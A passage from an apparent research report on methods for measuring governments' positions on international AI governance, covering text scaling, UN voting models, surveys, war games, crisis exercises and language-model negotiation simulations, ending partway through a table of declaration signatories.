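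Suppose two coders look for opposition to mandatory testing in 100 passages. Both mark the same 2 passages, each marks 5 that the other does not, and neither marks the remaining 88. They agree on 90 percent of the passages, but two people who each marked 7 passages at random would agree on about 87 percent. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.23, far below what most researchers would accept. This is a practical problem when coding positions on AI, because governments seldom reject a safety measure outright, so the most informative passages are rare.

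Perfect agreement between coders does not show that they are right. Two coders who read the same news report of Trump's APEC remarks would probably agree about his view of domestic rules, but both could be wrong, because news reports of the remarks differ on a key word.

Hand coding is best for questions about one governance measure, but researchers have mostly used it for broader comparisons. Brookings' *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* rated 34 strategies high, medium or low on six elements, including the range of industries and public services that each government meant to improve with AI. Few countries received the same set of ratings. The ratings describe each government's plans for its own economy, so they are weak evidence of what it would accept in a treaty.

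### The study of 56 national strategies

Computers can compare many more documents than people can. One common technique converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. The program then calculates the cosine similarity of two lists *u* and *v*:

similarity = (*u* · *v*) ÷ (length of *u* × length of *v*)

If each list had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers can use them to compare each passage with a description of a theme, even if the two use different words.

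In *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers compared the latest AI strategies of 56 countries in May 2026. They scored each text by its meaning, not its keywords, on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They combined some of these scores into two measures. "Governance orientation" is the balance between language about ethics and regulation and language about growth and innovation. "Functional emphasis" is how much a text stresses practical results, including growth, innovation, public services and data infrastructure.

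They also grouped the countries by their full profiles, which produced four clusters.

| Cluster | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Balanced (Ethics + Regulation) | France, Germany, Canada, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Growth-oriented (Climate + Data) | United States, Britain, Australia, Italy, Sweden, Brazil, Bangladesh |
| Balanced (Economic + Public) | China, India, Japan, Singapore, Estonia, Argentina |
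| Low-salience (Ethics + Regulation) | Finland, United Arab Emirates, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi |

Antoine and Chalmers conclude that the usual division into American, European and Chinese models is misleading. EU members are split between clusters, and India and Japan are not followers of China. This is a good reason not to assume that allies want the same things from AI. But countries in the same cluster will not necessarily act together. Japan and China may both want AI to improve public services and still disagree about chip controls, which the eight themes do not cover.

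The two combined measures also overlap, because growth and innovation count toward both. If a government adds several pages about growth, its strategy moves away from regulation on one measure and rises on the other. Some of the pattern on a map that uses these measures as axes could therefore come from how the researchers built them.

The study has sometimes been hard to separate from the choice of documents.

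The United States is in the growth-oriented cluster because Antoine and Chalmers used its 2025 AI Action Plan, a comprehensive policy document. They say that the shorter legislative recommendations of March 2026 would put the country elsewhere on the map, but they give no scores for that text. The difference is weak evidence that American policy shifted between 2025 and 2026, because a list of requests to Congress will discuss regulation more than an industrial plan does, even if the same officials wrote both at the same time.

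American policy did change in other documents. Researchers at Fudan University argue that the executive order of June 2026 and a later memorandum expanded the government's ability to see and control what frontier models can do, while continuing to speed up innovation. An analyst who still used the 2025 plan to represent the United States would miss this change.

*The state’s role in governing artificial intelligence* found the regional groups that Antoine and Chalmers did not. It combined hand coding with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Strategies from East Asia and the post-Soviet countries prioritized developing AI, those from the EU controlling it, and those from Britain, Ireland and the United States promoting private business. The two studies used different documents and categories, so each could accurately describe its own material. But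 an analyst should not rely on a bloc that appears under only one of the two sets of categories.

Countries without a strategy do not appear, and the 56 countries covered make up less than a third of the UN's membership. Coverage is improving. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that emerging economies adopted more than half of the new strategies in 2024.

### An instrument for comparing policy proposals

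In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) built a more detailed tool, mainly for American policy. They chose five possible goals of an AI policy: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They used 24 expert interviews and 91 model policies to divide these goals into 31 specific items, such as incident reporting and export controls.

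The program cuts each policy into overlapping passages of 200 words and compares every passage with the description of every item. For each item, it keeps the highest similarity in the document. It then weights the items to produce a score for each goal. In the safety score, for example, testing counts for 25 percent and whistleblower protection for 10 percent. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that these weights involve judgement and invite users to change them.

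Keeping the highest score prevents a short but important clause from being lost in a long law. It also means that a law with one paragraph on incident reporting can score as high on that item as a law devoted entirely to incident reporting.

The tool gave 73 of the 91 model policies their highest score on the goal under which the researchers had filed them. It was worst at separating safety from national security. The 20 policies filed under safety averaged 53.3 for safety and 54.7 for national security. Carvão and colleagues consider such overlap a finding, because cybersecurity belongs to both subjects. They are probably right about many of these laws, but the overlap is a serious limitation for research on threat perceptions. The tool could give similar scores to the policies of a government that fears a malfunctioning AI model and one that fears a foreign attacker.

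A more basic limitation is that the tool measures whether a subject is present, but not whether a provision promotes, restricts or exempts it. A law that required developers to test their models and a law that barred regulators from requiring tests could receive similar scores. Someone therefore has to read the relevant passages to determine the government's position.

Carvão and colleagues also gave the same 31 items to commercial language models, whose scores were much more extreme than the tool's. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the EU's Digital Markets Act 100 for antitrust and 2.5 for industrial policy, while the tool gave it about 50 and 39. The researchers think the language models' scores reflect the main subject and leave out the secondary provisions. But the tool may exaggerate how mixed policies are. Most of its similarity scores fall between 40 and 65, and the researchers concede that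 embeddings tend to compress scores into the middle of the range.

Language models can err in the other direction too. The project behind MIT's *AI Governance Map* used one to classify about 1,000 documents and found that it marked some as covering subjects merely because they contained governance language. Both that project and Carvão and colleagues drew on AGORA, an archive at Georgetown University. MIT describes the documents it used as mostly American, and Carvão and colleagues left foreign governments out of their larger test of 883 documents, so neither project shows how well these tools would compare, say, Indian and Brazilian policies. Researchers could find out by coding a sample from several countries by hand and checking the tools' scores against it.

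### Scaling speeches with Wordfish

Wordfish is a statistical model that places texts on a scale without any list of themes. Slapin and Proksch (2008), in *A Scaling Model for Estimating Time‐Series Party Positions from Texts*, demonstrated it by estimating the positions of German parties from 1990 to 2005. It assumes that politicians with different positions use the same words at different rates. The count of word *j* in text *i* follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with an average that depends on four quantities:

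log(average count) = *a_i* + *p_j* + *b_j* × *w_i*

- *a_i* adjusts for the length of text *i*, since long speeches contain more of every word.
- *p_j* is how common word *j* is in general.
- *b_j* is how strongly word *j* separates the two ends of the scale. A word that everyone uses equally often has a value near zero.
- *w_i* is the position of text *i*, which is what the researcher wants to know.

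The teaching page *Wordfish (Slapin and Proksch)* shows, with a small example, why document length matters. One document contains "welfare" 8 times among 11 counted words, and another contains it 3 times among 4. The word appears more times in the first document but makes up about the same share of both.

The word's weight determines how far apart two speakers appear. Suppose *a_i* and *p_j* are both 1 and the word "safeguards" has a *b_j* of 0.8. The model would predict that a speaker at position 1 says it about 16 times and a speaker at −1 about 3 times.

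The program estimates the positions and the word weights together from a table of word counts alone. Doubling every position and halving every weight would fit the counts equally well, so researchers fix the average position at 0 and the spread at 1. They also choose which end is positive. The program then adjusts the word values and the text values in turn until they stop changing. Researchers decide what the scale represents only afterwards, by looking at the words with the largest weights. Nanni et al. (2022) observe that researchers have interpreted such scales as left–right ideology in some studies and as attitudes towards European integration in others.

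Lowe describes the assumptions behind these models as "heroic" in *austin*, a software package that includes Wordfish. Two of these assumptions are that positions lie on a single scale and that words occur independently of each other once the speaker's position is known. Phrases violate the second assumption. A speaker who says "artificial" will usually say "intelligence" next, so the model counts one choice of phrase as two pieces of evidence and understates the uncertainty in its estimates.

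The Poisson assumption also allows too little variation in word counts, because speakers tend to repeat a word several times once they have used it. Däubler and Benoit used a version of the model that allows more, and applied it to categories that human coders had already assigned to party manifestos. This combination could work well for AI. Coders would decide whether a passage supports or opposes mandatory testing, and the model would estimate which positions tend to go together.

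Wordfish scores can also reflect differences in subject rather than position. If one minister talks about military drones and another about training civil servants, their vocabulary will differ even if they agree on both. Lauderdale and Herzog (2014) address this with Wordshoal, which scales each debate separately and then combines the results. It needs the same speakers to appear in several debates. Security Council members meet often enough to satisfy this requirement. *Estimating State Preferences from United Nations Security Council Speeches* (Bailey, Lee and Voeten) presents a separate model for the Council's speeches, developed because the Council has few contested votes.

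Trump, Burnham, Balakrishnan and Albanese all mentioned AI at the General Assembly in September 2026, but leaders' speeches there cover many subjects. Researchers would have to extract the passages on AI, which might leave too few words for a stable estimate. Official translations would also mix the translator's word choices with the speaker's. Vocabulary might differ mainly between countries that want computing power and countries that already have it, which would be weak evidence of who supports a limit on development.

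Comparisons over time are even harder. König, Marbach and Osnabrügge (2013) warn that researchers usually assume a party's position on a scale means the same thing in different countries and elections. The terms used for AI also change quickly. Trump's use of "super intelligence" in 2026 would look like a change of position if his officials had written "AI" the year before.

### Scaling votes with an ideal point model

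A yes vote means the same thing in every language, which makes votes easier to compare than speeches. Suppose that state *i* has its ideal point at *x_i*. Passing resolution *t* would lead to an outcome at *y*, and rejecting it would leave things at *n*. If the state's dissatisfaction grows with the square of its distance from the outcome, its preference for a yes is:

(*x_i* − *n*)² − (*x_i* − *y*)² = 2(*y* − *n*)*x_i* − (*y*² − *n*²)

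Writing *b_t* for 2(*y* − *n*) and *a_t* for *y*² − *n*² shortens this to *b_t* × *x_i* − *a_t*. States also vote for reasons that have nothing to do with the scale, so the model adds some randomness:

probability that state *i* votes yes on *t* = *F*(*b_t* × *x_i* − *a_t*)

The function *F* turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50 percent. The size of *b_t* shows how sharply a vote divides the states along the scale, and its sign shows which end of the scale is more likely to vote yes. A state at *a_t* ÷ *b_t*, halfway between the two outcomes, is equally likely to vote either way.

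Here is an invented example with five states and four resolutions.

| State | Require testing | Set a capability threshold | Adopt a verified limit | Reject all outside limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| D | No | No | No | Yes |
| E | No | No | No | Yes |

The model would put A and B at one end and D and E at the other. C would fall between them but closer to A and B, because it votes with them three times out of four and with D and E once. The last resolution would have a negative *b_t*, since the states that voted yes on the others voted no on it. The model can find these two groups without any information about the subject of the resolutions.

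If A is at 1, C at 0.4 and D at −1, and the testing resolution has a *b_t* of 3 and an *a_t* of 0, a common choice of *F* gives them a 95, 77 and 5 percent chance of voting yes, respectively. Other positions are also possible, because four votes can put the states in order but the distances between them depend heavily on the researcher's starting assumptions. The political scientist Michael Bailey published a method for such small sets of votes in 2001, though no method can recover distinctions that are not in the votes.

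If the five states also vote on incident alerts and only E votes no, E may be more extreme than D. Or alerts may be so popular that a state's place on the scale hardly matters, and E objects to one sentence of the proposal. With only that vote, the model cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Near-unanimous votes are even less useful in a large assembly. An assembly of 193 states contains 18,528 pairs of states. A vote of 97 to 96 puts 9,312 of these pairs, about half, on opposite sides. A vote of 192 to 1 separates only 192 pairs, about 1 percent, and a unanimous vote separates none. For the same *F*, the information a vote gives about a state's ideal point is *b_t*² × *P* × (1 − *P*), where *P* is the state's chance of voting yes. A vote therefore gives about thirteen times as much information about a state with a 50 percent chance of voting yes as about one with a 98 percent chance,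 if *b_t* is the same.

### Abstentions and changing agendas

*Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten, 2017) uses a model of this kind to estimate states' ideal points from General Assembly votes between 1946 and 2012. The model treats an abstention as a middle answer between no and yes. Each resolution has two thresholds, and a state votes no if its support falls below the lower one, abstains if it falls between them, and votes yes if it falls above the upper one.

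Treating abstention as a position between yes and no uses information that a simple vote count would discard, but it assumes that abstaining always means lukewarm support. A delegate may abstain because two ministries disagree or because a trading partner asked for it. Rosas and Shomer, in *Models of nonresponse in legislative politics*, show a related problem in legislatures, where standard methods assume that the causes of abstention can be ignored. They modelled the decision to abstain alongside the vote itself. Absences at the UN need similar care, since a small state may stay away to avoid offending either side.

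Another problem is that a changing agenda can make states' positions seem to shift when they haven't. If the Assembly votes ten times on a regional conflict one year and not at all the next, two states on opposite sides of that conflict would seem to have grown closer. To prevent this, Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten find resolutions with nearly the same content in different sessions and assume that the link between a state's ideal point and its vote stayed the same. If a state switches from yes to no on such a text, they attribute the switch to a change in the state's position.

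Häge and Hug (2016), in *Consensus Decisions and Similarity Measures in International Organizations*, object that this requires strong assumptions: that there is a single scale, that it means the same thing every year, and that the repeated resolutions divide states in the same way. They cite research on the US Congress that found such assumptions almost never held. AI would be a difficult case, because a resolution calling for "safe" systems might demand more in 2026 than in 2024 even if its wording were identical.

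### Decisions without a vote

Vote-based methods also miss most of what the General Assembly decides. Häge and Hug found that from 1945 to 2011, the share of resolutions put to a recorded vote ranged from about 10 to almost 50 percent, depending on the year. The Assembly adopted most of the others by consensus, including some important ones. In 1988 the US State Department began to include consensus decisions in its list of the Assembly's most important actions, starting with a resolution on Afghanistan.

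Häge and Hug propose counting a consensus decision as a yes from every state, which makes a large difference to simple measures of agreement. In the invented example, A and D disagreed on all four votes. If the five states also adopted six resolutions by consensus, A and D would agree on 6 decisions out of 10. Häge and Hug also recommend correcting for chance, which reduces this effect. A said yes 9 times out of 10 and D said yes 7 times, so they would agree 66 percent of the time by chance. Their chance-corrected score, or kappa, is about −0.18, which means they agree slightly less often than they would by chance.

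The correction helps, but it is debatable whether joining a consensus amounts to voting yes. Häge and Hug accept that a government may join a consensus under pressure or in return for a favour, but argue that governments also cast recorded yes votes for these reasons. When they reanalysed a well-known study of foreign aid, whether voting similarity helped to explain which countries received aid depended on how they treated consensus and chance agreement. Analysts should therefore check whether a conclusion about AI coalitions holds both when consensus is counted as a yes vote and when it is not.

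Researchers can also estimate positions from who sponsored a resolution, as *Estimating ideal points from UN General Assembly sponsorship data* (2022) does. Sponsorship can reveal differences even when there is no vote, as with China's 2024 resolution on AI capacity, which some members did not co-sponsor. A country may be missing from the list of sponsors because it opposes the resolution or because its mission is small and was too busy to sign on.

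### Can public documents reveal what a government would accept?

Governments write strategies partly to attract investors and reassure voters, so a strategy may contain little about international rules. Antoine and Chalmers place Finland in their "low-salience" cluster because its strategy engages only lightly with their eight themes. Yet Finland's president helped start the September 2026 call for control of frontier models. The score could describe the document accurately and still be a bad guide to how much the Finnish government cared about the issue.

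Consensus texts are also misleading because they can hide a country's objections. The United States let the 2025 resolution on the AI panel and Dialogue pass by consensus, then rejected global governance of AI a month later. Counting that consensus as an American yes would be formally defensible but would miss the objection that matters most for a stronger international body. Delegates often explain their reservations after a consensus decision, and researchers could hand code those statements to recover some of the dissent.

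The General Assembly has taken few recorded votes on AI, so researchers may use states' general voting records instead. Bailey and colleagues interpret their scale of Assembly voting as a state's position towards the liberal international order led by the United States. A state's place on the scale may help to predict whether it will join an American plan to secure chip supplies, but it is a doubtful guide to support for international limits on AI, which Washington opposes. Australia and Norway backed the September call, although their American ally did not. China also stayed out, which is hard to explain with a scale that places the United States near one end and China far from it.

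A second scale might capture such disagreements. *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting* (Bailey and Voeten, 2018) examines whether UN voting in general needs one. Estimating an AI scale would require enough divided votes on AI, covering more than one kind of measure. Votes on autonomous weapons alone might reveal little about positions on testing or incident alerts.

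With evidence from speeches and signatures as well, researchers could instead try to separate views on AI from general alignment:

position on an AI measure = constant + *d* × general alignment + remainder

If *d* is large and the remainders are small, states are mostly following their usual partners. Large remainders could reflect distinctive views on AI or coding errors. To tell which, researchers would need to measure a state's position from another source and check whether its remainder stays similar. Even then, the sources would not be fully independent, since the same foreign ministry may have drafted the speech, approved the signature and told the delegate how to vote.

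## What can interviews, surveys and simulations add?

Speeches, strategies and votes show only what a government chose to make public. China has not said whether it would accept a cap on AI development, so outsiders can't tell what limits it would privately accept. Public documents also reveal little about priorities. India wants wider access to AI and has taken no clear position on capability thresholds, but its speeches don't show how much access it would give up to avoid a threshold. Nor can documents record a government's reaction to an offer that nobody has made, such as guaranteed chips in return for inspections.

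Researchers can interview people who know a government well, survey the public whose consent it may need, or run simulations in which people or computer models play the government.

### Interviews and expert ratings

An interviewer can ask an official what the government would refuse. The answer needs some discounting, because negotiators gain by understating their room for compromise. Retired officials have less reason to exaggerate, but their knowledge goes out of date. Asking about past events, such as which demand a ministry dropped first, often helps because the official then has to describe something that happened. Interviewers usually promise anonymity, which makes people more candid but stops other researchers from checking the answers.

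Expert ratings turn this kind of knowledge into numbers. Researchers split a negotiation into issues and give each one a scale from 0 to 100. For mandatory testing, 0 might mean purely voluntary tests, 50 a legal duty to test, and 100 a ban on releasing any model that has not passed. Experts then rate each state's position, how much the issue matters to it (salience), and its influence over the result. A state rated 90 for position, 20 for salience and 60 for influence wants strict rules and could do a lot to get them, but probably won't try very hard. *The European Union Decides* (2006), by Robert Thomson and his colleagues, uses such ratings to study EU legislation, drawing on interviews with people who had followed the negotiations closely. Researchers can also use the ratings as inputs to bargaining models.

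Salience is hard to rate because experts are tempted to call everything important. One remedy is to have them divide 100 points among the issues for each state. A state's influence depends on the policy measure. The Netherlands, for example, has far more influence over export controls than over a General Assembly resolution.

The Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, collects such judgements in rounds. Each expert first answers alone. The organiser then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the ratings and the reasons for them, and the experts may revise their answers. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity keeps a famous professor or a former ambassador from dominating the group, though experts may still drift towards the middle because being the outlier is uncomfortable.

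Suppose five experts rate India's position on a capability threshold at 20, 25, 30, 80 and 85. None of them gave a rating near the average of 48, and the median of 30 doesn't show how much they disagree. Their reasons might show that the first three were thinking of a threshold that halts development, and the other two of one that only requires a report. The organiser should then ask about each threshold separately. If the experts still disagree about the same threshold, the organiser should publish every rating, and analysts should run any later calculation twice, once with India near 25 and once near 80.

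Close agreement among experts can also mislead. Five experts who all rely on the same retired diplomat are one source, so the organiser should ask each of them where their ratings came from.

No published survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have rated governments' positions, salience and influence on frontier AI measures, but one would be feasible. Rating all three for 20 states on eight measures would take 480 judgements, which is too many for one person. An expert who covered only three states would make 72, and about 34 such experts would give each state five raters.

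### What the public wants from AI rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature adds to a proposal's appeal. The proposals differed in their aim (people's safety or technological innovation), who would write the rules (governments or technology firms) and level (national or international). Each respondent compared nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

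| Country | Agreement that AI needs regulation (1–7) | Preferred aim | Preferred rule-maker | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Safety, but statistically uncertain | Governments | National |
| Britain | 5.54 | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Governments | International |
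| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |

Across all seven countries, aiming at safety raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by about 12 percentage points, roughly four times the effect of either of the other two features. That figure slightly understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 percent of pairs. When the aims differed, respondents must have picked the safety proposal about 60 percent of the time. The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare.

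People who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly, which fits the idea that fear shapes policy preferences. But their fear made much less difference to whether they wanted governments in charge or international rules. Support for international rules went with a general willingness to give up some sovereignty to solve global problems. A minister could likewise fear AI without being any keener on a treaty.

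The online panels in Britain, India and South Africa contained few people with little education, so Lundgren and Tallberg weighted some of those respondents more than 16 times as heavily as the average respondent. Only 47 percent of Indian respondents passed a demanding attention test. The main results pointed the same way without the weights and were slightly stronger among attentive respondents, so neither problem seems to explain the results.

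### Military AI and trust in major powers

In the second study, *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked about military AI. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. On a seven-point scale, respondents rated six uses, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

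Support was lower for uses that involved killing, and lower still when humans had less control over them. The autonomous defence system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain (3.89). This suggests that a promise to keep humans involved in attacks would be popular in all nine countries, while a broad ban on military AI would not.

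The belief that AI benefits society was the best predictor of support for military AI. Each extra point on that scale was associated with 0.45 of a point more support. People who were more willing to use military force were also more supportive. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people who saw more risk in AI supported its military use slightly more. They may have reasoned that their own army needs a dangerous technology because rivals will have it. Ordinary citizens would then be reasoning as states do in Jervis's security dilemma. But Jungherr and colleagues also suggest that some people regard AI as important and therefore rate both its risks and its uses highly. A single survey cannot separate these explanations.

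Respondents also said how much they trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly. Distrust of Russia was associated with more support for military AI in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, as was trust in the United States among Americans and Britons. Trust in China had no clear association with support anywhere, even in Taiwan. The European result roughly fits Walt's theory, since Russia is the nearest threatening power, but the result for Taiwan does not.

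These links are weak. Moving from complete trust in Russia to none would raise a Finn's expected support by about 0.3 points, while moving across the whole range of beliefs about AI's benefits would change it by about 2.7 points. The country-by-country analysis of trust was also not in the plan the researchers registered in advance, which makes a chance finding more likely.

### Why public opinion is a weak guide

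Public opinion does not determine governments' positions. The US government favours voluntary commitments, although Americans prefer compulsory safety rules. The Chinese public is unenthusiastic about the UN, but Beijing is asking it for a global framework. Lundgren and Tallberg judge that the EU's approach is the closest to what people want and the American approach is the furthest, even from what Americans want.

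Public opinion also differs too little between countries to explain why governments differ so much. Only about 5 percent of the variation in support for military AI was between the nine countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. National averages would therefore do little to explain why Britain wants to lead a push for global standards while the United States rejects global governance.

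Survey respondents must choose between options they may never have considered, and their choices do not show whether the issue would change their vote. Opinion may also follow policy if people adopt the view of a leader they trust. In China, where criticising official policy carries risks, some respondents may give the answer that seems safest.

Officials may not think like the average voter either. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs had a weaker preference for safety than others did, and a stronger one for government rule-making. Ministers and diplomats mostly come from this group, but its survey answers are still a poor substitute for their own views.

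Public opinion is more useful as evidence of what a government could get approved at home. Voters' worries may already have softened Trump's tone on guardrails after the midterm elections. Both surveys predate the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions, so repeating them would show whether the incidents changed people's minds. If American opinion shifted strongly towards safety, Congress could more easily require incident reports, whatever the president thought of the danger.

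### Games about a race to advanced AI

Governments have long used war games to explore situations that they cannot safely test. In *Intelligence Rising*, players compete to develop AI that would radically transform the world. Usually, two teams play states, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team picks two policy actions and decides how to spend its research effort without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams can also keep their choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens based on each team's budget and its scores for diplomatic, military and cyber power.

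*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Companies usually sided with their own governments, and nearly every game involved stealing AI models or research secrets. A bloc losing the race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Players found cooperation difficult and often deceived one another, even after agreeing to slow down. Yet good outcomes almost always required coordination between competitors. The facilitators came to think that an agreement would have to guarantee the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments.

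These results resemble the predictions of the Amadori model, including the attack by a state that is falling behind. But the games' designers shared many of the same ideas about AI races, so the results do not independently confirm the model. The evidence is what three facilitators remembered, and written records existed for only 17 of the 43 games. All three had helped create the game and had decided which actions succeeded. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators may have steered the stories.

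Most players were already interested in AI, and many were students. Of the 35 games that were not fully remote, 28 took place in Britain or the United States and none in China. The facilitators report that China was usually more consistent than the United States in reducing risk, but this reflects how these players imagined China. Even American players struggled to switch from portraying a Democratic US president to a Republican one.

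### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND's exercises examine a shorter period, the days after an AI crisis begins. Ten to 16 people play senior American officials who must advise the president. Within two hours, they discuss the crisis, learn how it has developed, and discuss it again. RAND's Rich Girven counts 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a simulation that begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI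 system had acted on its own, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly cooperate closely with China while mobilising against it.

The damage was the same in each case, so the difference must have come from the players' views of who caused it. This supports including blame in the definition of threat perception. It also makes the five days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's admission look more dangerous in retrospect.

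The exercise was not a controlled experiment, though, because the same players discussed the possible culprits together and RAND did not randomly assign different culprits to different groups. About two thirds of the 50 participants were analysts, not current or former officials.

A second *Infinite Potential* report (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of another scenario. American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence within a year, and then an American company claims to have reached it. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to hold China back or speed up American progress, while those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. This split roughly matches the dominance and extinction doctrines.

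In simulations, a shared fear did not produce agreement on how to respond. Ten exercises with 119 participants used a scenario in which a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. A third *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists the disputes that shaped the players' advice, including whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Restricting models leads towards testing and access controls on everyone's models, while concentrating on people leads towards better intelligence gathering, which needs no AI treaty.

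These exercises cannot show whether Beijing would accept the understanding that some players wanted, because nobody in them plays China. Running the same kind of exercise in several countries would help. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In Canada, the office that supports the prime minister and cabinet co-hosted a full day of scenarios in spring 2025, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. Officials probably reveal more about their instincts in these exercises than in speeches, but they can also be bolder than they would be with real lives and careers at stake.

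### Language models as negotiators

Language models can play every state in a simulated negotiation, much more cheaply than people can. A researcher gives each model a description of its state's interests and perhaps some of that state's policy documents. The models exchange proposals, revise a text and vote on it. Foreign ministries would not repeat the same negotiation a hundred times, but models can, so the researcher can change one clause, rerun the talks and count how often the result changes.

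*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) shows how a simulation study works, although it covers military decisions rather than treaties. In each simulation, one language model plays six nations over 14 turns. The nations choose from 30 possible actions and explain their reasoning, and another prompt summarises the results for the next turn. The study ran 30 simulations with each of three models. The nations have no real names, because a model's assumptions about real countries might otherwise affect its choices.

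Removing country names makes sense for studying the models, but it makes coalitions harder to predict, because the behavior of an anonymous "status-quo state" cannot show what India would do. If the simulation names India, the model's choices may reflect a stereotype of the country, which researchers can't easily separate from real knowledge.

Tests have found such biases. Jensen and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 400 expert-written foreign policy scenarios for their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*. The models often recommended less aggressive action when advising China or Russia than when advising the United States or Britain. Real governments do behave differently, so a difference between countries is not always a bias. Researchers need a standard for how an unbiased model would answer, which *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*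 (2026) aims to provide.

Evidence on the realism of simulations with language models is mixed. Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, found that all five models they tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and found considerable overall agreement but significant differences in which actions the two groups chose. Companies have since replaced the models in these studies, so newer ones may have different faults.

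A model can also reach a realistic decision for unrealistic reasons, so *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) treats behaviour, risk judgement and the framing of arguments as separate questions. This distinction matters when predicting responses to new offers. For example, a model might correctly predict that Singapore would oppose a halt, but based on the false assumption that Singapore does not fear AI. It would then wrongly predict that Singapore would still refuse if the superpowers accepted a halt first.

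Running a simulation more times reduces random error but not bias. Suppose simulated India's position on a 100-point scale varies between runs with a standard deviation of 20. The average would have a standard error of about 3.7 points after 30 runs and about 0.4 after 3,000. But if the model places India 15 points too close to Washington, the average would still be about 15 points off after 3,000 runs, and the small standard error would make it look very precise.

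Models also learn mostly from public text, so they have no special access to the limits a government keeps private. Simulated negotiations may be most useful for finding confusing clauses or suggesting compromises that researchers can discuss with people.

### Choosing and combining methods

| Method | What it measures | Cost | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Insiders' accounts of limits and priorities | Moderate, but access is difficult | Officials overstate what they would refuse |
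| Expert ratings and Delphi | Experts' estimates of position, salience and influence | Moderate; several experts per state | Experts share sources or read the question differently |
| Public surveys | Citizens' preferences | High; often 1,000 or more people per country | Governments may ignore them |
| Crisis games | Players' responses to invented events | A few hours for small games, up to a year of planning for large ones | Players are not the real decision-makers, and designers steer the story |
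| Language model simulations | How a model portrays states | Low per run | Stereotypes and public statements stand in for private views |

Researchers could combine several of these methods to study whether India might accept a capability threshold in return for guaranteed chips. They could use language models to find loopholes in a draft agreement, then ask experts on India to rate the revised text. Former Indian officials could then simulate the negotiation in small groups, with the chip guarantee offered to a randomly chosen half of the groups. If those groups accepted the threshold much more often than the others, that would be better evidence about the offer than any Indian government speech so far.

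## Which coalitions have formed since 2023?

Since November 2023, governments have signed summit declarations, a treaty and two appeals on AI, and have adopted a UN resolution. A signature is better evidence than a survey answer or a move in a game, because the government had to decide whether to sign a specific text. But most of these texts are not binding, and organisers often choose whom to ask, so a government that did not sign may have refused, been cautious or not been invited.

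The table follows the lists of signatories at launch. "No" means only that a government is not on the list.

| Text | Main demand | Who joined | US | China | EU | UK | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Recognise frontier AI risks and study them together | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing, November 2023 | Governments and companies cooperate on testing | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
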